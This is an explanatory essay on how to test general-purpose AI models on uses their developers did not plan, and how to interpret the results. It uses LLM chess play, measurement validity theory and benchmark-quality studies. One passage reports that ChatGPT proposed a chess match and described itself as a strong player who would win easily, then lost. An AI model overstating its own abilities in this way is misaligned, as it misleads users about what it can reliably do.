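# Testing general-purpose AI models on tasks their makers did not intend: what the results show and how to publish them fairly

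## What counts as a task the makers did not intend?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a developer trains on a very broad body of data and offers for many kinds of task. The best known are GPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). Users can ask such a model for almost anything, so they use it for work that the developer never planned, and sometimes for work that the developer expressly disclaims, such as answering questions about a rash or a tenancy dispute, or playing board games. Researchers and journalists then test how well the model does, often against a specialised tool, which is a product built and sold for one field. When the model does badly, a common reply is that nobody meant it for that task. The strength of that reply depends on what "meant" refers to, because people use the word for several different facts about a model.

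### The Atari match

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT play against Video Chess, a 1979 cartridge for the Atari 2600 games console. ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, seemed to have a large advantage, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 'got absolutely wrecked' by Atari 2600 in beginner's chess match* (2025). The Atari program ran in an emulator on its beginner level and looks only one or two moves ahead; the original console had a 1.19 MHz processor. When ChatGPT's replies attributed its early losses to the abstract piece icons, Caruso changed the icons. ChatGPT kept losing and conceded after about 90 minutes. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine*, the chatbot explained tactics well but lost track of captured pieces and confused rooks with bishops. All of this rests on Caruso's own account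 of one informal session.

Futurism took the result to mean that ChatGPT is less smart, at least at certain tasks, than a console almost 50 years old. Caruso's reason for caring was narrower and better. When critics told him he was comparing apples and oranges, he asked whether losing track of the board between turns was any different from "forgetting other crucial context in a conversation".

Hong's article for IBM's newsletter, *An Atari game from 1979 "wrecked" ChatGPT in chess*, makes the fullest case that the match was unfair. Chris Hay, an IBM engineer, told Hong that chess is a search problem in which the player works through a tree of moves and replies and evaluates where each branch leads. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a game of 82 single moves could be played in about 30^82 ways, a 122-digit number. Video Chess searches a tiny part of that tree, whereas a language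 model predicts the next word. Hay compared expecting chess from a language model to expecting it to be a girlfriend or a therapist, though many people do use it in those ways. According to Caruso, however, ChatGPT proposed the match and described itself as a strong player who would win easily. This complicates Hay's defence, as does the lack of any warning in the product that would have put off an ordinary user.

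### General models at the board in 2026

Hay thought ChatGPT could probably win at chess if it were allowed to write code and had a notepad for tracking the game. By his account, a next-word predictor should stay bad at chess without such help, but next-word predictors have improved without it.

On the standard Elo scale used in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points, so a 400-point lead means about ten points won for each one lost. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests, opened Game Arena, where models play one another. Its first chess ranking allowed text only, with no tools and no checking of moves. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gave the leader, OpenAI's o3, an estimated human rating of 1686. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini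 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were in the lead by February 2026.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public table by chessbenchllm, gives more recent ratings based on models' games against engines of known strength and against each other. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 2243, about the level of a strong club player, though from only 13 games (95% interval 2038 to 2449). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, was rated 1996 after 61 games. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o, the model in Caruso's match, was rated −53, below the 400 of a program that picks legal moves at random.

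A model that can explain tactics seems to finish below a random mover mostly because it breaks the rules. In chessbenchllm, a model gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. GPT-4o's first attempt was illegal about one time in six, while the random mover never forfeits. These figures are also evidence against The Decoder's explanation that ChatGPT lost to the Atari because it couldn't remember the board. The harness behind this table supplies the full position and move history on every turn, so GPT-4o had nothing to remember, yet it still made all those illegal moves. Forgetting may have hurt ChatGPT in Caruso's session, but it can't be the whole explanation.

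Not every 2026 publication is so favourable to the newer models. *ChessArena* (2026) put 13 models through more than 800 games, and none of them beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs. In the chessbenchllm table twenty model settings rank above Maia-1100. Nineteen of those belong to models from November 2025 or later, so the likeliest explanation is that *ChessArena* tested an older generation. (One-off game benchmarks go stale quickly, a problem that Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, proposes to handle with continuous re-testing.)

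Memorised games do not seem to fully explain the gains either. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of 100 program-generated positions that appear nowhere else. The best model solved under 40% of them in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Five human players, most rated between 1700 and 2400, solved between 40% and 75% of samples of about 20 puzzles. Dedicated chess engines are still much stronger. The main computer-chess championship admits only engines with an estimated rating of at least 3000.

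### How developers make a model, and what others build on it

The developer first trains the model on broad data. This involves splitting a very large collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each token that came next. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | all previous tokens). The developer doesn't have to specify a task, but if the collection contains chess games, predicting the next token sometimes means predicting a good move.

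Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI mentioned in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that the company chose to include chess games in the training data of GPT-4, the predecessor of Caruso's model, and used only games between players rated 1800 or higher. That doesn't make GPT-4 a chess program, but "they never designed it for that" is less precise than it sounds.

In the second step, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant. People rate sample answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ash Minhas of IBM told Hong that this training makes models sound helpful and confident, which would explain the boasting before the Atari match. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The second step can also suppress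 abilities the model gained in the first. In the chessbenchllm table, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model for completing text, scores 1643, while gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model from the same family, scores −500. Other differences between the two may contribute, but a gap of over 2,000 points is hard to attribute to chance.

Other companies, or the developer itself, can then build a specialised tool on top of a general-purpose model. They may train the model further on material from one field, connect it to a database, or join it to other software. The label on such a product can be misleading. Princeton's Queen, which plays chess and explains its moves, combines a small off-the-shelf language model with a board-reading network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives Queen's rating as 2697.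 Without the engine network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

For this reason, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4o was a model inside it. The most important component in testing is the harness, the software that feeds a model information, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. The harness in *LLM CHESS* (2025) offers three commands (show the board, list the legal moves, make a move) and withholds the history of the game. Kaggle's organisers published their harnesses and prompts along with *Game Arena* (2026), so that outsiders can see what each model had to work with. The harness can have a very large effect on scores. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar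 puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one run, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Five senses of "intended"

The EU's AI Act, which Burden and colleagues set out to apply, defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't list them. So a task can't be unintended merely because it is missing from some official list, and a person who calls it unintended must have one of these in mind:

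1. The training objective doesn't reward it. In the first step the objective is predicting text, which rewards anything that helps with prediction, whether or not anyone had it in view.
2. Later training didn't target it. The developer collected no ratings, graded problems or practice environments for the task.
3. The documents don't permit it. These are the terms of use, the usage policies and the model card.
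4. The marketing doesn't promise it.
5. Most users don't do it.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document to accompany a model. Its section on intended use lists the main uses, the expected users, and the out-of-scope uses, where developers should warn of contexts in which users might be tempted to try the model. OpenAI's 2019 card for GPT-2 ruled out any use that requires the generated text to be true. By that standard, nearly everything people now do with ChatGPT would be out of scope. Large developers' cards are now mostly long reports on safety tests, and the limits on use tend to be in separate policies.

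For GPT-6 Astra, chess shows how widely the five can differ. The training objective probably rewards playing chess, if Astra's training data resemble GPT-4's. Outsiders can't tell whether later training targeted it. At their "high" settings, GPT-5.5 rates 378 in the chessbenchllm table, GPT-5.6 Sol, released three months later, rates 1587, and Astra rates 1996. OpenAI may have added chess practice, or general training in reasoning may have carried over. The usage policies don't mention chess. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims the lead in fields such as software engineering, cybersecurity and science, and chess is not among them. But it also calls Astra the world's most intelligent model, and a buyer could fairly expect such a model to know the rules of chess. As for users, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), put games and role play together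 at about 0.4% of messages.

Health questions are almost the opposite case. They are intended in most senses, but in the third sense a large share of them is arguably against the rules. About 6% of messages in the same study concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. OpenAI had 262 physicians help build a test of health answers in 2025, which suggests deliberate work on them, and the Chinese edition of its Astra announcement names health as a field of major progress. But the usage policies of October 2025 bar tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved.

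A use can also move from one side to the other. For years people took their symptoms and test results to ChatGPT without any product for the purpose, which was a repurposed use: one that the maker hadn't planned, stated or supported. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records, and researchers soon tested how well it tells emergencies from minor complaints. OpenAI states that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. The popular use became an official product, and the disclaimer stayed. Anyone who says that a health test falls outside the intended use now has to give a date and a product as well as a sense of the word. (Medical-device law has its own term, "intended purpose", which turns mainly on what the maker's documents and marketing say.)

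### Four claims a tester may make

Much of the quarrel over the Atari match came from people defending different claims about it. A tester of a repurposed use may be claiming any of these:

1. The model can do the task. This is a claim about capability, meaning what the model does reliably under suitable conditions, and it calls for serious elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance out of it.
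2. This product does the task well. Here the thing under test is the whole system as a customer meets it, default settings included.
3. This product does the task better than that one. The claim needs two products and a defensible way of setting up each.
4. People should, or should not, rely on it for the task. That depends on the first three and also on what errors cost, what the alternatives are, and how people would really use the product.

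Caruso's session is decent evidence for the second claim, but only for one product in one month. It showed that unmodified ChatGPT, with a patient helper, played terrible chess. It also supports a narrow version of the third claim, since the cartridge won. The headlines went further and made the first claim, about what language models can do at all. One session with one model is weak evidence for that, and within eighteen months models of the same broad kind were playing at club strength. Hay was mostly defending the fourth claim. He thought people use ChatGPT for too many things, and a person can think it plays chess badly and still consider the match a poor test of its worth.

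A model can pass the other tests and still fail on the fourth claim. A chess player who wants the best move has no reason to ask GPT-6 Astra, which costs more than $1.50 per game, when the far stronger engine Stockfish is free. chessbenchllm predicts that the models will do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. Someone with a worrying symptom at night may have no better free alternative, so a mediocre test score could still be a reason to ask the model, or to be very careful with its answer.

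## Can a test outside a model's intended use measure a capability?

A test outside a model's intended use can measure a capability, but a score alone never proves that it did. Under the theory of measurement that psychologists and educators developed for exams and personality tests, the evidence must support the particular conclusion someone draws from a score, and the makers' intentions carry no special weight. So we can't tell whether the Atari match measured anything just from its clear winner or from the complaint that nobody built ChatGPT for chess.

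### Validity belongs to a use of the score

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional bodies publish jointly, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity therefore depends on what the scores are used to conclude, although people often speak of it as a fixed property of the test. For example, a driving theory test can support the conclusion that a person knows the road signs, but not that the person can park.

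The psychologist Samuel Messick did much to establish this view. He also named two general ways a score can mislead about a construct, meaning an ability or quality that testers want to measure but can't observe directly. The test can leave out part of the construct, or it can measure something else as well, as when a maths exam full of long word problems partly measures reading.

Under Standard 1.4, anyone who interprets scores for a use that nobody has validated must justify the new interpretation with a rationale and, if necessary, new evidence. This applies to a law professor who gives a chatbot the bar exam and concludes that it could advise clients, and to a company that advertises the result.

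The Standards were written for tests of people. When the test-taker is an AI model, the tester may be using both the test and the model for something they weren't designed for. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates the danger with a dog that takes an intelligence test. The test may work very well for people, but the dog scores zero, partly because it can't read. Dogs have some intelligence, so the zero reflects the mismatch between the test and the animal.

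The mismatch can also make a test-taker look more capable than it is. An examiner who sees a candidate do well on a bar exam assumes the candidate has many other abilities that the exam never checked, such as noticing a missing page in a contract. These abilities tend to go together in people, but whether they do in a language model is an open question each time.

A chess match relies on fewer such assumptions because it tests how well a model plays chess by having it play. The Atari match therefore needed less justification than a bar exam result would, as long as the conclusion was limited to chess, the product tested and the conditions of the match. Robert Caruso also suggested that a chatbot that loses track of a board may lose track of a conversation. This was a new interpretation in the sense of Standard 1.4, and he had no separate evidence for it.

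(There is a dissenting view of validity. Denny Borsboom and colleagues, in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), argued that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores, which makes validity a property of the test after all. But the dog is a problem on this view too, since differences in canine intelligence don't cause differences in written answers.)

### From a tax exam to tax advice

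The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed, in *Validation* (2006) and other works, that testers should lay out the steps from a performance to a decision and defend each one. The steps are usually scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a general chatbot answers 450 of 500 exam-style tax questions correctly, or 90%.

**Scoring** turns the answers into marks. The answer key has to be correct and use the right year's thresholds. If the chatbot writes free text and a program extracts its final answer, the program has to extract that answer accurately.

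**Generalisation** is the step from these 500 questions to all the questions of this kind that the examiners might have set. This is the link that statistics can help with. If the questions are an independent random sample, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.34 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 87.4% to 92.6%. Real exams often break the independence assumption. If the 500 questions concern 100 imaginary taxpayers, with five questions each, errors will tend to cluster by taxpayer. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same taxpayer, the interval widens to roughly 86.1% to 93.9%.

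**Extrapolation** is the step from exam questions to the questions of, say, a self-employed designer. The confidence interval doesn't cover this step. Fifty thousand exam questions would shrink it to about half a percentage point without showing how well the chatbot would answer the designer. An exam question states the facts that matter, but the designer may ask whether a laptop is deductible without mentioning that the children use it too, which a good adviser would ask about. A tax return also takes many judgements. If it took ten, and the chatbot got each one right 90% of the time independently, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time. To support this step, a tester would need something like real conversations with self-employed people, graded by tax advisers.

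Medical regulators already apply this point to people. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) imagine a practice considering hiring a "Dr. A.I." because of its excellent licensing exam results. They point out that medical students in the UK must pass a clinical and professional skills assessment as well as a knowledge test. Since a knowledge test isn't enough for the people it was designed for, there seems little reason to rely on it alone for a chatbot.

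**Decision** is the step from expected performance to what somebody should do. It depends on which errors make up the missing 10%. In the tax case, a model that caused fifty small overpayments would score the same as one that left income undeclared fifty times. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exams, but language models sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose.

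### How much evidence does a claim need?

The further a claim goes beyond what the tester measured, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework on this principle. It distinguishes constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, from criteria, which testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on a particular textbook's questions.

Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is a claim about a criterion and fairly close to the evidence. Another concludes that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. This is a claim about a construct, and it goes much further beyond the evidence. It may well be true, but the olympiad score alone isn't enough to support it.

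They want testers to work out whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, whether it concerns the same property that they measured, and whether the argument has to pass through a construct on the way. They then distinguish five kinds of validity. Applied to the tax exam, these come out roughly as follows:

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | What a tester of the tax chatbot would check |
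|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the test covers the relevant cases | How many of the 500 questions are about self-employment |
| Criterion | Whether scores agree with, or predict, an accepted standard | Whether chatbots with higher scores give advice that accountants rate higher |
| Construct | Whether the test measures the intended ability and nothing else | Whether scores follow other tax tests more closely than they follow a history quiz |
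| External | Whether results hold in other settings | Whether accuracy survives when clients use their own words |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores | Whether developers start training for the exam at the expense of harder cases |

Salaudeen and colleagues also argue against discarding a test because it fails for its most ambitious purpose. Olympiad accuracy may be a poor measure of reasoning and still support a narrower claim. I think this is the right attitude to most tests of unintended uses, because the usual fault is a headline that somewhat overstates a usable result.

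### What it means for a model to have a capability

So far "capability" has meant what a model does reliably under suitable conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a more exact definition, based on the probability that a model solves a given problem. The model has the capability if this probability is above a threshold δ, and the problem is out of its reach if the probability is near zero. The threshold excludes lucky guesses. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, but few people would call that an ability to solve it.

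*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for stable patterns across groups of similar questions instead, and treats one failed question as an observation that still needs a diagnosis. Burden adds that a capability shouldn't change with the mix of easy and hard questions. The largest maze a system can reliably solve meets this condition, but its success rate on a set of mazes doesn't. Elo ratings in chess partly meet it, because they take the strength of opponents into account.

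Reliable success still isn't enough to show a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man named Kevin who reliably separates Ming vases from forgeries. He might have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by condition, if the forgeries in this collection happen to be the shabby ones. Either way, his success doesn't show that he can detect forgeries. Language models do similar things. GPT-4, for example, had memorised much of a well-known dataset for testing causal reasoning. This is a case of contamination, where test questions or answers are in the training data.

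Harding and Sharadin therefore borrow an old idea from the philosophy of action: you can do something if you would succeed if you tried. Their version for models, slightly simplified, is this:

A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across questions whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

The background conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the rest of the harness. "Directed at doing X" stands in for trying, and requires no wishes or intentions. Under the proposed behavioural test for it, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?". If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and changing "+" to "plus" should not. A model instructed to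 answer 57 to everything will fail the first check.

To evaluate a capability, the tester runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and looks for a set of conditions in which the remaining ones reliably succeed. Discarding non-attempts can matter a lot for uses that a developer discourages. Suppose 30 of the tax chatbot's 50 lost marks came from refusals to give tax advice. It then got 450 of 470 attempts right, or 95.7%, which is a better figure than 90% for a claim about what the model can do, though 90% is better for a claim about the product. Harding and Sharadin allow for both claims by distinguishing a generic ability from an ability in a particular deployment, where a content filter, for example, may block every answer the model could give.

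There are several problems with the account:

- **Some models can't try.** Imagine safety training so thorough that no prompt ever gets a model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that it would succeed if it tried, yet we would want to say that the training removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this and suggest an amendment: there must be some action practically available to the model, meaning one that it has a real probability of taking, by which it would succeed.
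- **The behavioural test is too crude as it stands.** If the tester changes 23 + 34 to 24 + 33, a model that adds perfectly will still answer 57. The test should require a new output only when the right answer changes. Many tasks also have several good answers. A strong chess player may choose a different good move when someone rewords the request, and that doesn't show a lack of trying.
- **Incompetence can look like not trying.** A model that is bad at addition may give different wrong answers to different wordings. The test classes these as non-attempts, the tester throws them out, and the score goes up. Harding and Sharadin do warn against strong conclusions when few attempts remain, so a tester should at least report how many outputs they discarded.
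- **"Some background conditions" is very generous.** Nobody can try every prompt, so a tester can never fully establish that a capability is missing.

The last two problems seem the most serious in practice. Both favour the model, which matters when a developer uses this sort of reasoning to explain away a bad result. Still, testers should meet the central demand, which is to find out what the model was doing before counting a success or a failure.

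### Competence and performance

Harding and Sharadin rely on the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous in the 1960s. Competence is the underlying knowledge or ability, and performance is the behaviour we see. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of nerves. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Identical conditions can hold back one kind of system more than another, so a gap in performance between a person and a machine needn't reflect a gap in competence.

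Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but take its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf define competence without referring to knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can hide this competence.

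A model can do badly on a test because the task makes an extra demand. Hu and Frank tested whether language models track grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The models often did better on this second test because it didn't require them to judge grammar, which is a separate skill. In another case, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

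Too little computation can also cause a model to fail. Models often fail when they must answer at once but succeed when they can first write out intermediate steps. An experimental model called Huginn shows a similar effect without written steps, because testers can choose how many times it repeats its internal processing. In one test, it had to work out what was too big in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars and having to get larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

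The remaining factor is interference inside the model. Small networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can contain a correct general method but still get new sums wrong because memorised answers interfere with it.

Someone who wants to defend a model can attribute almost any failure to an auxiliary demand of the task. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the construct being tested. Whether a demand meets the second condition depends on how the tester defines the construct. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at letter puzzles when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models did badly without tools. Their objection holds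 only if counting is not part of the ability being tested.

The same question applies to the tax chatbot. If it fails because the designer never mentioned the children, the failure is auxiliary to a claim about knowledge of tax law but central to a claim about giving tax advice. A tester should therefore decide which claim to test before looking at the errors.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the opposite mistake, which is dismissing a machine's success because it used a method humans don't use. A machine that applies a general method of addition is competent at addition even if the method is unfamiliar, whereas one that looks up sums in a giant memorised table is not. Similarly, Chris Hay's point that chess is a search problem may help explain why GPT-4o played badly, but it is no reason to discount a later model that wins without an explicit search.

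Looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure, but outsiders usually can't do that with commercial models. They can instead remove the suspected factor and test again, as chessbenchllm in effect did with memory by supplying the full position on every turn.

### What benchmark papers do in practice

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well researchers support their claims about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used keyword searches, a first screening by a language model and a manual check to narrow these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. Then 29 experts reviewed the papers, answering the same questions about each.

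Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most did not support the generalisation link in Kane's chain, the easiest one to calculate. Some evidence that the benchmark measured the intended construct appeared in 53.4% of the papers.

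These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that appeared only in specialist journals or came directly from companies. Many tests of general models in medicine and law were published in these ways, and they could be better or worse than the benchmarks reviewed.

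Bean and colleagues turn their findings into an eight-point checklist: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, build a representative set of tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the claim to validity. They apply it to GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems. GSM8K's creators wrote new problems, explained what they meant to measure, and reported variation between runs. They also gave their model a calculator because arithmetic slips could obscure its reasoning. But they did no error analysis, and models later did markedly worse on fresh problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on such maths problems, but that the claim that it measures "logical reasoning" needs more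 support.

One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics competition for teenagers. It forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. That is sensible for people working by hand, but it means a model's AIME score won't predict how well the model handles awkward numbers.

### Estimating a capability from many tests

If any single benchmark is a flawed measure, many benchmarks together may do better. Psychologists study personality this way, inferring a smaller number of underlying traits from answers that rise and fall together. Kearns (2025) adapts the method to language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that became public in 2026.

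Language models differ from people in one awkward respect: bigger ones tend to be better at nearly everything. A standard analysis can therefore find a "general ability" that is mostly size under another name. Kearns puts size into the model explicitly, and calls the result the structured capabilities model. In compact form it is

B′ = L[w log n] + E

It is easier to follow in two steps. For language model j with nⱼ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the level of capability c is

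capability(c, j) = w(c) × log nⱼ + ε(c, j)

and its score on task i is

score(i, j) = the sum over all c of L(i, c) × capability(c, j) + e(i, j)

Here w(c) is how strongly capability c grows with model size, and L(i, c) is how much task i draws on that capability. The error specific to a task, such as one caused by a confusing format, is e(i, j). The last term, ε(c, j), is how much better or worse model j is at capability c than its size would suggest. Without ε(c, j), every capability would be a multiple of log size.

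The prime on B′ marks a transformation that adjusts for guessing. A raw score b becomes log[(b − g)/(1 − b)], up to a shift and a rescaling, where g is the score expected from pure guessing. On a task with two options, g is 0.5, so a raw score of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score and becomes log 1, or zero.

Kearns fitted five capabilities to the results of 4,395 downloadable models on 19 groups of multiple-choice tasks from one collection, BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include counting objects, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled items. A standard analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns's analysis, which transformed the scores and added a term for model size, found that the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion due to size. That conclusion looks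 too strong. Transforming the scores seems to account for most of the change, because the split was almost the same without the size term, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

The more useful experiment was about prediction. Kearns left out one group of tasks at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. The weakest 80% of scores on the missing group then served to work out how much it drew on each capability, and Kearns predicted the top 20%. The average squared errors, on the transformed scale, were:

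| Method | Average error on the held-out scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Rival method, which compresses the scores without allowing for task-specific error | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The new model predicted performance better than size alone did on all 19 groups. This is decent evidence that scores on some tasks help predict performance on others, even after accounting for model size.

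Its lead over the rival method is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 groups, and about 70% of the difference in the averages comes from one group, which concerns sequences of events in time. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), but that test does not account for both methods having predicted the same 19 groups. A paired test on the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

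The held-out tasks were also unfamiliar only in a limited sense. They came from the same collection as the other tasks and used the same multiple-choice format, and Kearns accepts that they are contrived and don't resemble real situations. To apply the method to the tax chatbot, somebody would have to include graded conversations with real clients among the tasks and check whether exam scores predict those grades.

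## What do a success and a failure each show?

A clean success shows that a model can do the task under the conditions of the test. A failure usually shows much less, because the model may have failed for reasons other than inability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, one set-up in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it has the ability, whereas nobody can try every set-up that might have worked.

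However, a model can pass without having the ability being tested if the questions were in its training data, or if it found a shortcut, as Kevin did when he sorted the vases by condition. Lenient scoring can also produce a pass. For example, a program that checks only the final position of a puzzle will pass a model that made an illegal move to get there.

Failures have more rival explanations than successes do. The testers may have made too little effort to elicit the ability, for instance by trying only one hurried prompt, or their instructions may have been unclear. The model may have refused, or the software may have cut its answer off. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.272 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which it normally scores about 0.92. The testers had left on a mode in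 which the model reasons at length before answering, and it often hit the output limit before it reached an answer. They noticed the problem because they knew roughly what the score should have been. Someone testing a model on a task that nobody has tried before has no such figure for comparison.

### The example in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change our minds. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do some task. With weak elicitation, a capable model fails 40% of the time and an incapable one fails 95% of the time (it occasionally gets lucky). These numbers are made up, but not outlandish. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable is

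P(capable | failure) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

The same calculation covers the other cases:

| Result of the test | How often a capable model gets it | How often an incapable model gets it | Chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, weak elicitation | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| Failure, good elicitation | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Success, weak elicitation | 60% | 5% | 92% |
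| Success, weak elicitation, leaked questions | 60% | 50% | 55% |

With weak elicitation, a success multiplies the odds of capability by 12, while a failure divides them by only about 2.4. This asymmetry depends on the quality of the test. With good elicitation, a failure divides the odds by 9.5, which makes it nearly as informative as a success that multiplies them by 12. If the questions have leaked, so that an incapable model passes half the time, a success is almost no evidence of capability.

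The tester's initial confidence matters too. If the tester had been 90% sure the model could do the task, a failure under weak elicitation would still leave a 79% chance that it can. This is why it was reasonable to disbelieve the Qwen3-8B result and look for a fault in the test.

### What a model's errors can reveal

A tester can learn more from which questions a model gets wrong than from its score. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a language model's errors reflect the task it was trained for, predicting the next word of internet text. They compared this with human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. They predicted from the training task that models would do better when a task is common on the internet, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input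 is probable text. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where probability shouldn't matter.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. The size of the shift also mattered. Shifts of 13 are over 100 times more common in internet text than shifts of 12, although they are no easier to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right lengths, so GPT-4 seems to have picked up something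 from the cipher and filled in the rest with plausible English.

Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31.

A tester who used only ordinary sentences with a shift of 13 would therefore have overestimated GPT-4's general ability to decode shift ciphers, while one who used only scrambled sentences with a shift of 12 might have concluded that it had no such ability. McCoy and colleagues also turn the complaint that nobody built these models for the task into a testable prediction of where the models will make errors, based on how they were trained.

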